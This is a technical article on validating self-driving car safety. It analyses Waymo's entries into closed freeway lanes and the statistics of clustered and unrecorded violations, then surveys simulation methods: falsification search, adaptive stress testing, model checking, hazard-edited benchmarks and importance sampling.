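According to the first filing, the May entries happened because the cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because they failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that doesn't recognise the zone has the wrong drivable area, but if it recognises the zone and enters anyway, the fault is in how it ranks its rules.

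Suppose a crew closes the right-hand lane of a freeway. The lane is 3.7 metres wide, and a car 2 metres wide drives down the middle of it. The true edge of the drivable area is now the lane line on the car's left, and the car's right-hand corners are 2.85 metres beyond that line, so the margin is −2.85 metres. If the car hasn't detected the closure, it measures to the old edge on its right and computes a margin of +0.85 metres. A runtime guard that uses the same perception computes the same wrong margin.

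If the fault lies in the ranking, the car computes −2.85 correctly but still enters the closed lane, because another rule, such as "keep a metre away from debris", outranks the closure. Swapping the two rules isn't enough, because the car would then hit a stopped lorry rather than enter an empty closed lane. A better ranking might put avoiding a crash first, then staying out of closed lanes, then keeping a comfortable distance from objects.

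The right repair depends on the cause. In April the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs, so a better ranking would not have helped. For May, the filing doesn't break down the seven entries by cause. If four came from the ranking and three from recognition, a perfect ranking would have prevented only four. The two causes can also combine. If a planner assigns only a 30% probability to a lane being closed, it may give the closure 30% of its normal weight, so that a minor hazard outweighs it. This looks like a ranking fault, but the repair has to be made in perception.

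Waymo's June software addressed both. According to NHTSA's closed-lane filing, it improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more suitable priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned work zones in advance and to allow more help from remote staff once a car had entered one. Advance information helps because it doesn't depend on the car's cameras, but it can't cover unannounced closures. The April entries were all into planned zones.

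### Flooded lanes and hidden officers

A lane can also fall outside the drivable area because the car physically cannot use it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep and "proceeded at reduced speed". The road was in San Antonio, and the car ended up in a submerged lane, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow for such water on faster roads without stopping.

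Here the car had noticed the problem, so the fault lay in how it responded to an uncertain detection. Suppose one in 50 of the flooded patches that a car detects is too deep to cross. If the car slows for all of them, it still drives into the one that is too deep and breaks the constraint, only at a lower speed. Stopping for all of them obeys the constraint, but the car then stops 49 times on a fast road for water it could have crossed, and another driver may run into it. The formula for the drivable area needs a threshold for the probability that the water is too deep, above which the car treats the water as outside the area. Recordings of drivers on dry roads can't supply that threshold.

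Waymo's interim remedy uses operational controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and weather with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy, which was still in development. The interim measure should protect passengers, but it means that a later record without flooding incidents would not be evidence that the cars had learned to stop.

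On the same day as the second closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another about officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. In signal temporal logic, the rule is "stay stopped until the officer signals to go". Losing sight of the officer doesn't satisfy the "until" condition, so the software has to retain the instruction while the officer is hidden. Waymo finished installing the update for this on 6 November.

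### Seven cars on one day

The spring entries did not occur independently. Of the 13, seven fell on one day and five on another. If 13 entries were spread at random over the roughly 180 days between the start of public service and 18 May, any particular seven would share a day with probability 1/180⁶. There are 1,716 ways to choose seven from 13, so the chance that some day has seven or more is at most about 1 in 20 billion. Traffic and the number of closures vary daily, but not enough to explain this clustering.

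The cars can fail from a common cause because they run the same software. A layout of cones that misleads one of them will probably mislead the next. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, so a driver who misreads a closure is usually followed by others who read it correctly.

Suppose that a fleet passes 100 closures without an entry, with seven cars passing each one. If the 700 passes are treated as independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/700, or 0.4%, on the entry rate per pass. Now suppose that the software misreads a share s of all closures, and that a car enters a misread closure with probability q. The probability that none of the seven cars enters a given closure is then 1 − s[1 − (1 − q)⁷]. The probability of no entries at all 100 closures is 5% when s is about 0.03/[1 − (1 − q)⁷], and the entry rate per pass is sq.

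| Chance that a car enters a misread closure (q) | Number of independent passes with the same value as evidence | 95% upper bound per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 700 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 522 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 198 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 100 | 3.0% |

In the last row, all the cars at a given closure do the same thing, so the second to seventh cars add no evidence, and the fleet has effectively run 100 independent tests, one per closure.

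Successive tests of a single car can depend on each other in a similar way. Let p be the overall probability of a violation per test, and suppose that the probability rises to r straight after a violation, perhaps because the car is still on the same stretch of road. To keep the overall frequency at p, a violation must then follow a clean test with probability p(1 − r)/(1 − p). For small p, the probability that n tests are all clean is about e^(−np(1 − r)), and the upper bound is

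p ≈ 3 / [n(1 − r)].

With r = 0.9, violations come in runs of ten on average, and the bound is ten times the usual one. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.03%.

Both models lead to the same correction. A clean record bounds how often groups of violations start, so the bound on the violation rate is the rule-of-three bound multiplied by the average group size. Waymo's 13 spring entries fell on three days, an average of 4.3 per day. With groups of that size, a million clean freeway miles would bound the rate at 13 entries per million miles, not 3. A record without violations can't show how large the groups would be, so the developer has to take the size from an earlier version or a simulation, or cautiously count all the passes through one closure as a single test.

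Because these entries cluster, the fleet can also limit the harm if the first car to enter a closed lane alerts the others within minutes, so that they can avoid that road. Alerts make the clusters smaller but don't make the first entry less likely, and they work only if a person or system notices the first car's mistake.

### A quiet summer

Neither Wilkins nor Rivers mentions an entry in the 14 weeks from the return to freeways on 25 June to 1 October. If there were none, it would have been natural to conclude in September that the June software had worked.

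The strength of that evidence depends on whether one counts entries or the days on which they occurred. The 13 spring entries occurred over about 26 weeks of public freeway service, an average of one every two weeks. If the new software had changed nothing and entries were independent, seven more would have been expected over the summer, and the chance of none would have been less than 1 in 1,000. But the 13 entries fell on only three days. At that rate, 1.6 such days would be expected over the summer, and the chance of none is 20%. The quiet interval could therefore plausibly have occurred even if the update had no effect.

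Fourteen weeks without an entry put the 95% upper bound on the rate at three entries per 14 weeks. At that rate, an average of 1.1 entries would be expected in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November, but there were eight. If entries were independent, the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 40,000. If three of the eight fell on 5 November, there were at most six days with entries, and the chance of six such days is still only about 1 in 900. Unless the other five entries also fell close together, clustering alone doesn't explain the discrepancy, and something else must have changed, such as the number of closures, the amount of freeway driving or the software.

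These calculations are rough because they measure exposure in weeks. The best measure would be the number of closures the cars encountered, followed by freeway miles. NHTSA's closed-lane filing gives neither, so no one can compute a rate of entry from it. Waymo's total mileage is no substitute because it includes city streets. The spring baseline also omits the "other events", and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of that period.

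A period without entries into closed lanes may include very few encounters with closures. Suppose the old software entered one in every 200 closures. Showing with 95% confidence that the new software does better would take about 600 closures without an entry. A fleet that encounters 50 closures a week would need 12 weeks. If the operator also routes the cars around nine tenths of the closures, the fleet would need more than two years, and the remaining closures are likely to be the unannounced and badly marked ones.

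The update of 6 November was partly of this kind. Its stated purpose, in the filing Wilkins quotes, was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three cars entered closed lanes three days later. Eight entries in 37 days is one every four or five days, so even if the update had done nothing, three days without an entry would have been about as likely as not. The problem therefore came to light quickly partly by chance. After the nationwide pause, the number of driverless entries should be zero, but so is the exposure, n, and the rule of three gives no bound when n is zero.

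### Old miles and new software

Frequent software updates can keep any single version from completing a test. Verifying the example requirement of at most one unjustified departure per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of driving without one, or 30 days for 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day. If the developer releases new software every four weeks, each version drives only 280,000 hours before it is replaced. If a tenth of that driving is on freeways, each version has 28,000 freeway hours, which even without an unjustified departure can only show a rate of at most one per 9,300 freeway hours.

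The developer might combine the records of ten clean versions, which together drove 2.8 million hours. The rule of three then limits their average rate to about one departure per 930,000 hours. But one bad version could account for that entire average, so the limit for each version is still one per 93,000 hours. The eleventh version, which is about to go on the road, isn't in the record, so the developer still needs a reason to think it is no worse than the others.

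Waymo's June update shows why that reason may be hard to give. It raised the priority of construction zones relative to other freeway hazards. A car that used to avoid debris by moving into a closed lane should now stay in its lane and brake, or pass closer to the debris. Evidence from before June about how well the cars avoid debris therefore comes from software that ranked these hazards differently. A change that only improved the recognition of cones would have made less of the earlier evidence outdated, though it could still cause needless braking for cones beside an open lane.

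The cars changed along with the software. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, because only those cars could drive on freeways without a human driver. The November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations, and 16% more cars than the June recall. Presumably some sixth-generation cars had started driving on freeways between the two recalls, and their sensors and software had no freeway record from the spring.

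Violations continued after a fix around school buses as well as in closed lanes. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars to find out whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal, most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. That alone doesn't prove the update was useless, because the cars may have met many more school buses afterwards. But it does show that an installed remedy can't be assumed to work until someone has measured how the new software behaves around school buses.

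### Violations missing from the log

A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't record that it entered one. In the example above, the planner and the guard both compute a margin of +0.85 metres, and so does any program that later searches the log for negative margins. The ranking fault is easier to find because the car's log contains the negative margin, −2.85 metres. An automated count will therefore tend to miss recognition failures, and may lead engineers to attribute too much of the problem to the ranking.

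Some violations become known through other people. Another driver filmed the car on Interstate 280, for example, and the video spread on social media before the DMV announced its ban. NHTSA's closed-lane filing contains no account of how Waymo learned of each spring entry. When an empty car drives through a work zone at three in the morning, there may be no witness who knows it shouldn't be there.

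If each violation enters the record with probability s, independently of the others, the recorded rate is s times the true rate. A clean record of n miles then gives an upper bound of 3/(sn) on the true rate. The bound doubles if half of all violations go unrecorded and is ten times as high if nine in ten do.

A shared blind spot is worse, because the same monitor misses every violation of a certain kind. Let w be the probability that the monitor can't detect this kind at all. Even a car that violates the constraint constantly then has a clean log with probability w, so for a true rate λ the probability of a clean log is

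w + (1 − w)e^(−λn).

A 95% bound is the value of λ that brings this probability down to 0.05. If w is 3%, λn has to be 3.9 instead of 3.0, so the test needs 30% more miles. If w is 5% or more, the probability stays above 0.05, so no number of clean miles gives a 95% bound. The developer first has to show that the monitor works, for example by having staff drive through staged closures and counting how many the monitor flags.

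Inaccurate records can also mislead when they contain the failures, as in the logs that Salako and Muhammad studied, which count missed dangers and false alarms together. Suppose a monitor judges 10,000 situations, 100 of them dangerous, and makes ten mistakes, which looks like 99.9% reliability. If all ten mistakes were missed dangers, it missed 10% of the dangers. If all ten were false alarms, it missed none, although by the rule of three its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. The combined count is the same in both cases, so choosing a cautious prior can't show which one occurred.

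With a second, independent source of reports, an analyst can estimate how many entries both sources missed. Suppose the company's monitor finds ten entries in a year and the road agency's cameras find eight, with four entries on both lists. The cameras caught four of the monitor's ten, which suggests that they catch 40% of all entries. Their eight entries would then be 40% of an estimated total of 20. The two lists contain 14 different entries, which leaves an estimated six that neither source found. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to find the same obvious cases. That seems likely, since a car that weaves between cones attracts more attention than one that follows an unmarked closed ramp. An analyst could also compare schedules of planned closures with the recorded path of every car to find entries that the car had not detected and no witness had noticed.

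### Isolated incidents or an imminent hazard

In June, Waymo described its problem as "an area of improvement regarding performance around freeway construction zones", according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. In November it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the Route 101 entries involved no injuries or collisions, as Potter reports. A spokesperson described the recalls as "standard steps" in how the company validates and refines its technology. Waymo also points to its low overall crash rates and says its data confirm that it is making roads safer.

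The DMV found that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman, quoted by Rivers, said this was because robotaxis kept entering active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment are present. The department noted that this had continued despite earlier corrective measures.

The two positions rest on different measurements, and both can be accurate. Crash rates average over all of Waymo's driving. Driving through closed lanes must be a tiny part of that, so a serious problem there would barely change the rates. The 24 entries without a collision also don't prove much about how dangerous an entry is. Even if each were an independent test, the rule of three would allow a collision rate as high as one in eight entries, and because the entries were grouped, even that bound is too optimistic. The people at risk in a work zone are also mostly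 road workers, who gain little from a robotaxi's good record elsewhere.

"Isolated" accurately describes how few days had entries, but not what happened on those days. Entries also recurred after two software updates, which supports the DMV's decision because it shows that Waymo had twice returned cars to the freeway, or kept them there, without knowing that the repair was sufficient. Restricting only freeway driving seems proportionate, since it leaves the city service running, and most of the favourable evidence comes from that service.

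Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter's account of these conditions includes no numerical target. If the target were no more than one entry per 1,000 closures, at 95% confidence, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an entry, all with the same software. The closures would have to be different, because sending ten cars through each of 300 closures could provide only 300 independent tests. Waymo is still driving on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this evidence at lower risk. It would also have to count the entries that the specialists prevented.

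## Searching simulations for a violation

Waymo learned that its cars would enter closed lanes after they had done so on public roads. In a simulator, engineers can look for such violations beforehand, and they can choose the situations instead of waiting for traffic to produce them. Engineers call this search falsification. It is a loop:

1. Choose values for the scenario's parameters, such as the position and speed of another car.
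2. Simulate the planner in that scenario.
3. Compute the rule's margin, which is negative if the planner broke the rule.
4. If the margin is positive, change the parameters in a way that should lower it, and simulate again.

The loop needs a formula, a simulator and a permitted range for each parameter, but no recorded violation.

### A search over cut-ins

Suppose the car under test is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car moves into its lane g metres ahead and holds a lower speed. The planner takes 1 second to react, then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match. If the speeds differ by Δ, the gap shrinks by Δ metres during the reaction time and by Δ²/12 metres during braking. The rule is always (gap > 0), so its margin is g − Δ − Δ²/12. The engineers let g range from 10 to 40 metres and the other car's speed from 15 to 30 m/s.

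| Simulation | Gap (m) | Other car's speed (m/s) | Margin (m) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 22.9 | Shorten the gap |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 12.9 | Raise the speed |
| 3 | 20 | 27 | 16.3 | The margin rose, so lower the speed instead |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 1.7 | Shorten the gap |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | −3.3 | Stop, because the cars collide |

In practice nobody has a formula for the margin in terms of the parameters, so the search program has to run the simulator to get each value. The size of the margin still guides the search. A benchmark's 0-or-1 compliance result is a poor guide because it would have been the same for all of the first four simulations.

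The collision in the fifth simulation is useful to the engineers because a better planner would have avoided it. A planner that reacted in half a second and braked at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car in 11.3 metres, within the 15-metre gap. If the program had kept lowering the margin, it would have ended at a gap of 10 metres and a speed of 15 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 14 metres even with instant braking at 8 m/s², so the engineers would have learned little about the planner from that collision.

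### Random sampling and optimisation

The simplest way to choose parameters is at random. In the cut-in example, about a fifth of the permitted combinations end in a collision, so random sampling would take about five simulations to find one, the same as the guided search. Random sampling becomes impractical when a violation requires many parameters to fall within specific ranges. If ten parameters must each fall in a particular fifth of their range, only about one combination in 10 million produces a violation.

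*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) compares several methods on 21 standard test rules. One rule says that a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Seven numbers set the throttle over time and three set the brake. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a margin of +0.42, while full throttle throughout gives −0.21, a violation. Random sampling found no violation in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best optimiser, which fits a simple model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next parameters to try, needed 4.8 simulations on average. But on another of the 21 rules, random sampling needed fewer simulations than any of the specialised tools entered in the 2025 competition that uses these rules.

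An optimiser can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change raises the margin even though a violation exists elsewhere. A common remedy is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a step that raises the margin, but it doesn't always work. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) selected test formulas that simulated annealing had falsified in 55% to 90% of runs, so the other 10% to 45% of runs missed an existing violation.

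When the margin is flat, an optimiser can't tell which way to change the inputs. Some of the 21 rules concern the car's gear, which takes only whole values, so the margin stays at a level such as 0.5 while the throttle changes. A related problem arises when a rule combines quantities on different scales, because the quantity with the largest numbers can dominate the margin (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

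In Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak's own method, a language model proposes the parameters. To break the speed rule, a small model needed 25 simulations on average when the prompt gave it unlabelled numbers, and 1.4 when the prompt included the formula and identified the inputs as throttle and brake. On six of the 21 rules, a larger model's first proposal caused a violation in every run. It did badly where the names gave no hint. For one rule about a neural network controller, it found a violation within 100 simulations in one run out of ten, while random sampling found one in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average. It also found no violation of two of the gear rules.

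### The most likely path to a failure

A search that only lowers the margin takes no account of how often a situation occurs. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem formally:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E.

Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is what the surroundings do (for example, a pedestrian speeds up or a sensor misreads a distance), P is the probability of the whole sequence, and E is the set of failures.

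For the cut-in example, suppose gaps average 35 metres with a standard deviation of 8, speed differences average 2 m/s with a standard deviation of 4, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The most likely collision is then a cut-in about 22 metres ahead by a car that is 11.4 m/s slower. It is nearly three times as likely as the collision in the table, and more than 400 times as likely as the one at 10 metres and 15 m/s.

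*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif et al., 2019) applies the method to a simple driving program approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the car's sensor errors. It uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty at each step that is larger for more unusual steps. A run that ends without a collision receives a further penalty of 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian, so the search can learn which changes bring the two closer even before it finds a collision.

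The search produced a collision in each of the three scenarios, but the pedestrian was to blame in two of them. Only the third collision points to a repair, because there the driving program was at fault for ignoring anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) therefore counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the steps. They judged the response at each step by the rules of responsibility-sensitive safety, which also supply the safe-distance formula in an earlier section. Before this change, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Afterwards, it had behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, sensor errors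 kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

Repetition is another weakness. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the original method kept finding the same case, in which the leading car had stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. Corso, Du and colleagues added a reward for failures whose paths differ from those already found. *Dynasto* (2026) also looks for varied failures. It trains an adversary to provoke failures through its driving, then uses an evolutionary search to vary the starting positions.

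*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) includes a variant, developed on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A company that updates its software every few weeks could use it to search directly for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

### Exhaustive search of a simplified model

All these methods try one case at a time and can miss a violation. Model checking considers every possible behaviour of a system, but it needs a description simple enough to analyse mathematically. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) presents VIVAS, a testing framework that uses model checking to generate scenarios and then runs them in the full simulator.

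The simplified model has three motorway lanes, with the tested car in the middle one, and two other cars. Time advances in steps of one second, each car is a point, and the space around the tested car is a grid of cells. To get a scenario, the program gives the model checker a claim that the scenario cannot happen. One such claim is that if car 1 is ahead on the left while car 2 is alongside on the right, the two cars are never both directly ahead later. The model checker looks for a counterexample, a second-by-second account of how the two cars reach those positions. A converter turns that account into instructions for the CARLA simulator.

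Pairing every arrangement of the two cars with every later one gives 4,096 scenarios, of which the researchers selected 144. They ran each in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, which makes 1,728 runs for each of four publicly available driving systems.

| Driving system | Runs with a crash into a car ahead | Runs that did not reach the goal | Scenarios that occurred as planned, of 144 | Of these, scenarios with a crash |
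|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 90 | 32 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 64 | 1 |
| TF++ | 228 | 230 | 86 | 24 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 35 | 5 |

TCP had the fewest crashes because it stopped whenever another vehicle approached in the next lane, but this also meant that it usually failed to reach its destination. Interfuser crashed in the scenario described above, but only in rain at night. When Car 2 cut in at close range, Interfuser still had the throttle at 75% and braked only after the impact. None of the four systems drives faster than 5 m/s, so they were traveling at 18 km/h or less when these failures occurred.

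Even with Interfuser, 54 of the 144 scenarios never occurred as planned. The simplified model limits acceleration to 5.6 m/s², but some of CARLA's cars reach 12 m/s², and the tested car's speed varied more than the model allows for. As a result, the other cars often arrived in the wrong place.

In VIVAS, the model checker analyses a stand-in for the planner. König, Heinzemann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, instead translated part of a real planner's code, more than 1,000 lines for deciding on lane changes. Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing the planner for motorways. The other cars in the model may drive very rudely, but the tested car can always avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking at up to 8 m/s². Every collision is therefore one that the planner could have prevented. The model checker found two faults:

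- The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead. When that car pulled out of the lane and sped up while the one beyond it braked hard, the planner accelerated into the braking car.
- The planner checked only the neighbouring lane before a lane change, then waited two seconds. A car two lanes away could move into the same space in the meantime.

The team confirmed both faults by replaying the scenes with the full driving software. With one or two other cars, the model checker found a counterexample within about a minute, and with ten it took about 20 minutes. Algorithms that can also prove that no collision occurs took hours with two other cars and 5.7 days with four. The method is not yet practical for planners that are large neural networks, such as most of those in this article's earlier sections on learning.

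### Adding hazards to recorded scenes

Simulated streets look different from real ones, which matters for a planner that works from camera images. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish unusual cases that engineers find in existing recordings from cases that engineers generate. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by editing hazards into real recordings.

They defined 21 tasks in six families: sudden emergence (such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle), lane blockage, narrow gaps, signals and rules, conflicts at intersections, and damaged road surfaces. A vision-language model compared each task with 850 scenes from the nuScenes dataset and found 3,446 of the 17,850 task-scene pairs suitable. An image editor then added the hazard to the camera views without changing the rest of the scene. An automated review kept 3,181 edited scenes. People checked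 168 of them and accepted 163.

The human driver's recorded path may run through the new hazard, so it can't serve as the correct answer. Luo and colleagues instead mark the hazard as a four-sided region on the ground and compare the planner's path with it. A collapsed road surface, for example, becomes a hole in the drivable area. The unsafe rate is the share of scenes in which the car's outline enters the region. A second score also accounts for clearance. It is 0 if the car enters the region, and otherwise the car's distance from the region divided by the required distance, capped at 1. If a task requires 1 metre and the car passes at 0.4 metres, the score is 0.4. Stopping, yielding and driving around the hazard can all score 1.

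All seven planners did badly. The best, ST-P3 from 2022, entered the hazard region in 78.1% of scenes and had an average clearance score of 21.0%. The worst, DrivoR from 2026, entered it in 92.1% and scored 4.9%. Impromptu VLA changed its path most in response to the edits, by 2.2 metres on average, but still entered the region in 78.9% of scenes.

These figures show that good results on ordinary scenes don't carry over to such hazards, but they don't measure how often the planners would fail in ordinary driving, because every scene contains a hazard. Each planner also produced only one path per scene and never drove it, so the test can't show whether the planner would have braked half a second later.

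### Listing the risks before counting coverage

ExceptionDrive's results cover only the 21 tasks that its developers thought of. Wherever test cases come from, engineers need to know which kinds of risk are missing, and they can't learn that from the number of cases. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, August 2026) proposes a protocol in which engineers list the risk categories, then find test cases for them, and then report how well each category is covered.

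Hüger, who works at Cariad, tried this on detecting pedestrians in camera images. A language model suggested categories, and an engineer reduced them to six that simple signals could identify: night, people near or behind vehicles, small or distant people, blur, glare and crowds. Each category's weight reflected how serious it would be to miss a pedestrian, how often the condition arises, how hard detection is and how likely people are to trust the system too much. A program then picked the 200 images with the highest total weight from a pool of 1,000.

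The detector missed a pedestrian in one of the listed conditions in 98.5% of the picked images, compared with 34.0% of 200 images picked at random. This comparison overstates the benefit of the selection method, because only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any category and images outside the categories couldn't count. A random selection could therefore be expected to reach about 37% at most. The detector was very small and missed somebody in nearly all the categorised images, however they were chosen.

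The coverage report is more useful. The selection included both of the pool's night images and none of its three images with glare, so the test provides almost no evidence about either condition, and the protocol requires the engineers to state this next to the results. The language model had also suggested a category for people at pedestrian crossings, but Hüger dropped it because no simple signal could identify it. Without a written list, nobody reading the results would know that this category was missing.

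### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation can't be used to estimate the violation rate. The rule of three assumes that cases occur as they would in operation, but a search program picks cases for their low margins, and each choice depends on earlier results. Ten thousand simulations without a violation therefore can't be counted as ten thousand cut-ins on the road.

Independent random draws give a bound only on the share of the parameter range that leads to a violation. In the cut-in example, that share is 21%. If drivers' gaps and speeds followed the distribution assumed in finding the most likely collision, only about one cut-in in 400 would end in a collision. If drivers favoured the dangerous part of the range, the collision rate could exceed 21% by just as much.

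A violation found by a search proves that the planner can fail in the simulator, but it doesn't give a failure rate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one. Engineers who repair that failure can't tell how much of the total risk they have removed.

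An empty result is stronger evidence when the search is better at finding faults, which engineers can measure by planting known faults in the planner. If a search finds a planted fault in 55% of runs, the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is about 1 in 3,000, so ten empty runs are good evidence that the planner has no fault that is equally easy to find. They are no evidence about situations outside the permitted parameters, so a search over gaps and speeds on open lanes would never have found that Waymo's cars drive between cones.

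An exhaustive check covers every case in its model, but its proof applies only to that model. After König and colleagues repaired both faults in a simplified version of the planner, the model checker proved that the repaired version never causes a collision with a car ahead. The proof assumes three straight lanes, one-second steps and perfect knowledge of the surroundings, and the team says it is unclear what such a proof means for a real car. They try to make the model cautious by letting its traffic behave worse than real traffic. This produces some false alarms, which engineers can identify by replaying each counterexample in the full simulator. If the modelled traffic behaved better than real traffic, the proof might not hold on a real road, and engineers would have no counterexample to replay.

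## Estimating the rate of violations by simulation

To estimate how often a planner breaks a rule, engineers need to simulate situations as often as they occur on the road, or correct for the difference. A search can't provide this estimate.

### The cost of plain simulation

Suppose a car takes a bend with its right side 1 metre from the edge of the drivable area. Gusts and sensor errors push it sideways, and its drift from the planned path at the tightest point is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. The car leaves the drivable area if it drifts more than four standard deviations to the right, which has a probability p of about 3.2 in 100,000.

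Here p comes from a table of the normal distribution. For a real planner nobody has such a table, and engineers have to run the simulator. Plain simulation, also known as Monte Carlo simulation, runs N independent passes and reports the share that end in a violation. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN).

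The product pN is the expected number of violations, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 of them. For the bend, that takes 3.2 million runs. If each run needs ten seconds of computing, one processor would take a year. Testing a planner that barely meets the example requirement of one departure per 100,000 hours would take 10 million simulated hours.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes violations common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let x be the drift in standard deviations, f(x) its real probability density, and I(x) a function that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Then p is the integral of I(x)f(x). Multiplying and dividing by another density g leaves the integral unchanged:

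p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over values of x drawn from g, the proposal distribution. The engineer therefore draws the drifts from g, counts each violation as w(x) = f(x)/g(x) instead of 1, and divides the total by N. On average this gives p, provided that g can produce every violation that f can.

For the bend, a natural choice for g is a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on the edge at x = 4. The weight is then

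w(x) = e^(8 − 4x).

About half the runs now leave the road. A run that just crosses the edge counts as 1/2,981 of a violation, and one that drifts five standard deviations counts as 1/163,000.

The variance of a single weighted result is the average of I(x)w(x)² under g, minus p². That average is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is e¹⁶ times the probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than eight standard deviations. Subtracting p² leaves about 4.5p², so the relative error is √(4.5/N). An error of 10% takes about 450 runs, fewer by a factor of 7,000, which reduces the computing time from a year to 75 minutes.

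In theory, an even better proposal g would produce only violations, in the same proportions as f does. Every weight would then equal p. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) shows that a single run would then give the exact answer. But writing down that proposal requires knowing p and where all the violations are, so practical methods try to approximate it.

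### A second edge

If the road also has an edge 1 metre to the car's left, the true probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. Suppose an engineer overlooks the left edge and keeps the proposal centred on the right one. Only about one in 1.6 million billion runs drawn from that proposal crosses the left edge, so in practice the estimate is 3.2 in 100,000, half the true rate.

Nothing in the output looks wrong, because batches of 450 runs still agree to within about 10% and a larger batch settles on the same wrong figure. In theory the method is still correct on average, because a rare run that crossed the left edge would carry a weight of around 50 billion. But getting enough of those runs to bring the error down to 10% would take about 10¹⁷ runs in total, far more than plain simulation needs. An engineer who knows about both edges can centre half the runs on each, which brings the number of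 runs needed back to about 450.

Published tests contain the same kind of error. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, tested a standard method on a problem with three separate failure regions. The method missed the third region, and its average estimate was 24% off, although repeated estimates varied by only 7%.

Estimates can also be stable and wrong for other reasons, so agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that an estimate is right. In Helal and Elvira's *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), an older method estimated a failure probability at 82% when it was 7.3%, with a spread of 6% between repetitions. On a problem with 80 random inputs, the same method's estimate was about 40 million times too low, with a spread of 50%.

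A common precaution is to draw some of the runs from the real distribution f, which statisticians call a defensive mixture. If a tenth of the runs come from f, no weight can exceed 10, which limits the damage from a missed region. A violation at the overlooked edge could no longer have a weight of 50 billion. But 450 runs will almost never reveal a missed region like this one, because only one run in 316,000 would cross the left edge. A 95% chance of seeing at least one such violation takes about 950,000 runs.

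### Splitting

Splitting replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. Subset simulation is the form that suits the bend. The program runs a batch of ordinary passes and keeps the tenth that drift furthest to the right, here those beyond 0.32 metres. It generates more such passes by making small random changes to the gusts and sensor errors in the ones it kept. It rejects any change that brings the drift back below 0.32 metres, and accepts the others in a way that preserves their natural frequencies. About a tenth of the new passes drift beyond 0.58 metres, and the program repeats the procedure with that as the threshold.

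| Drift to the right | Probability, given the previous level | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
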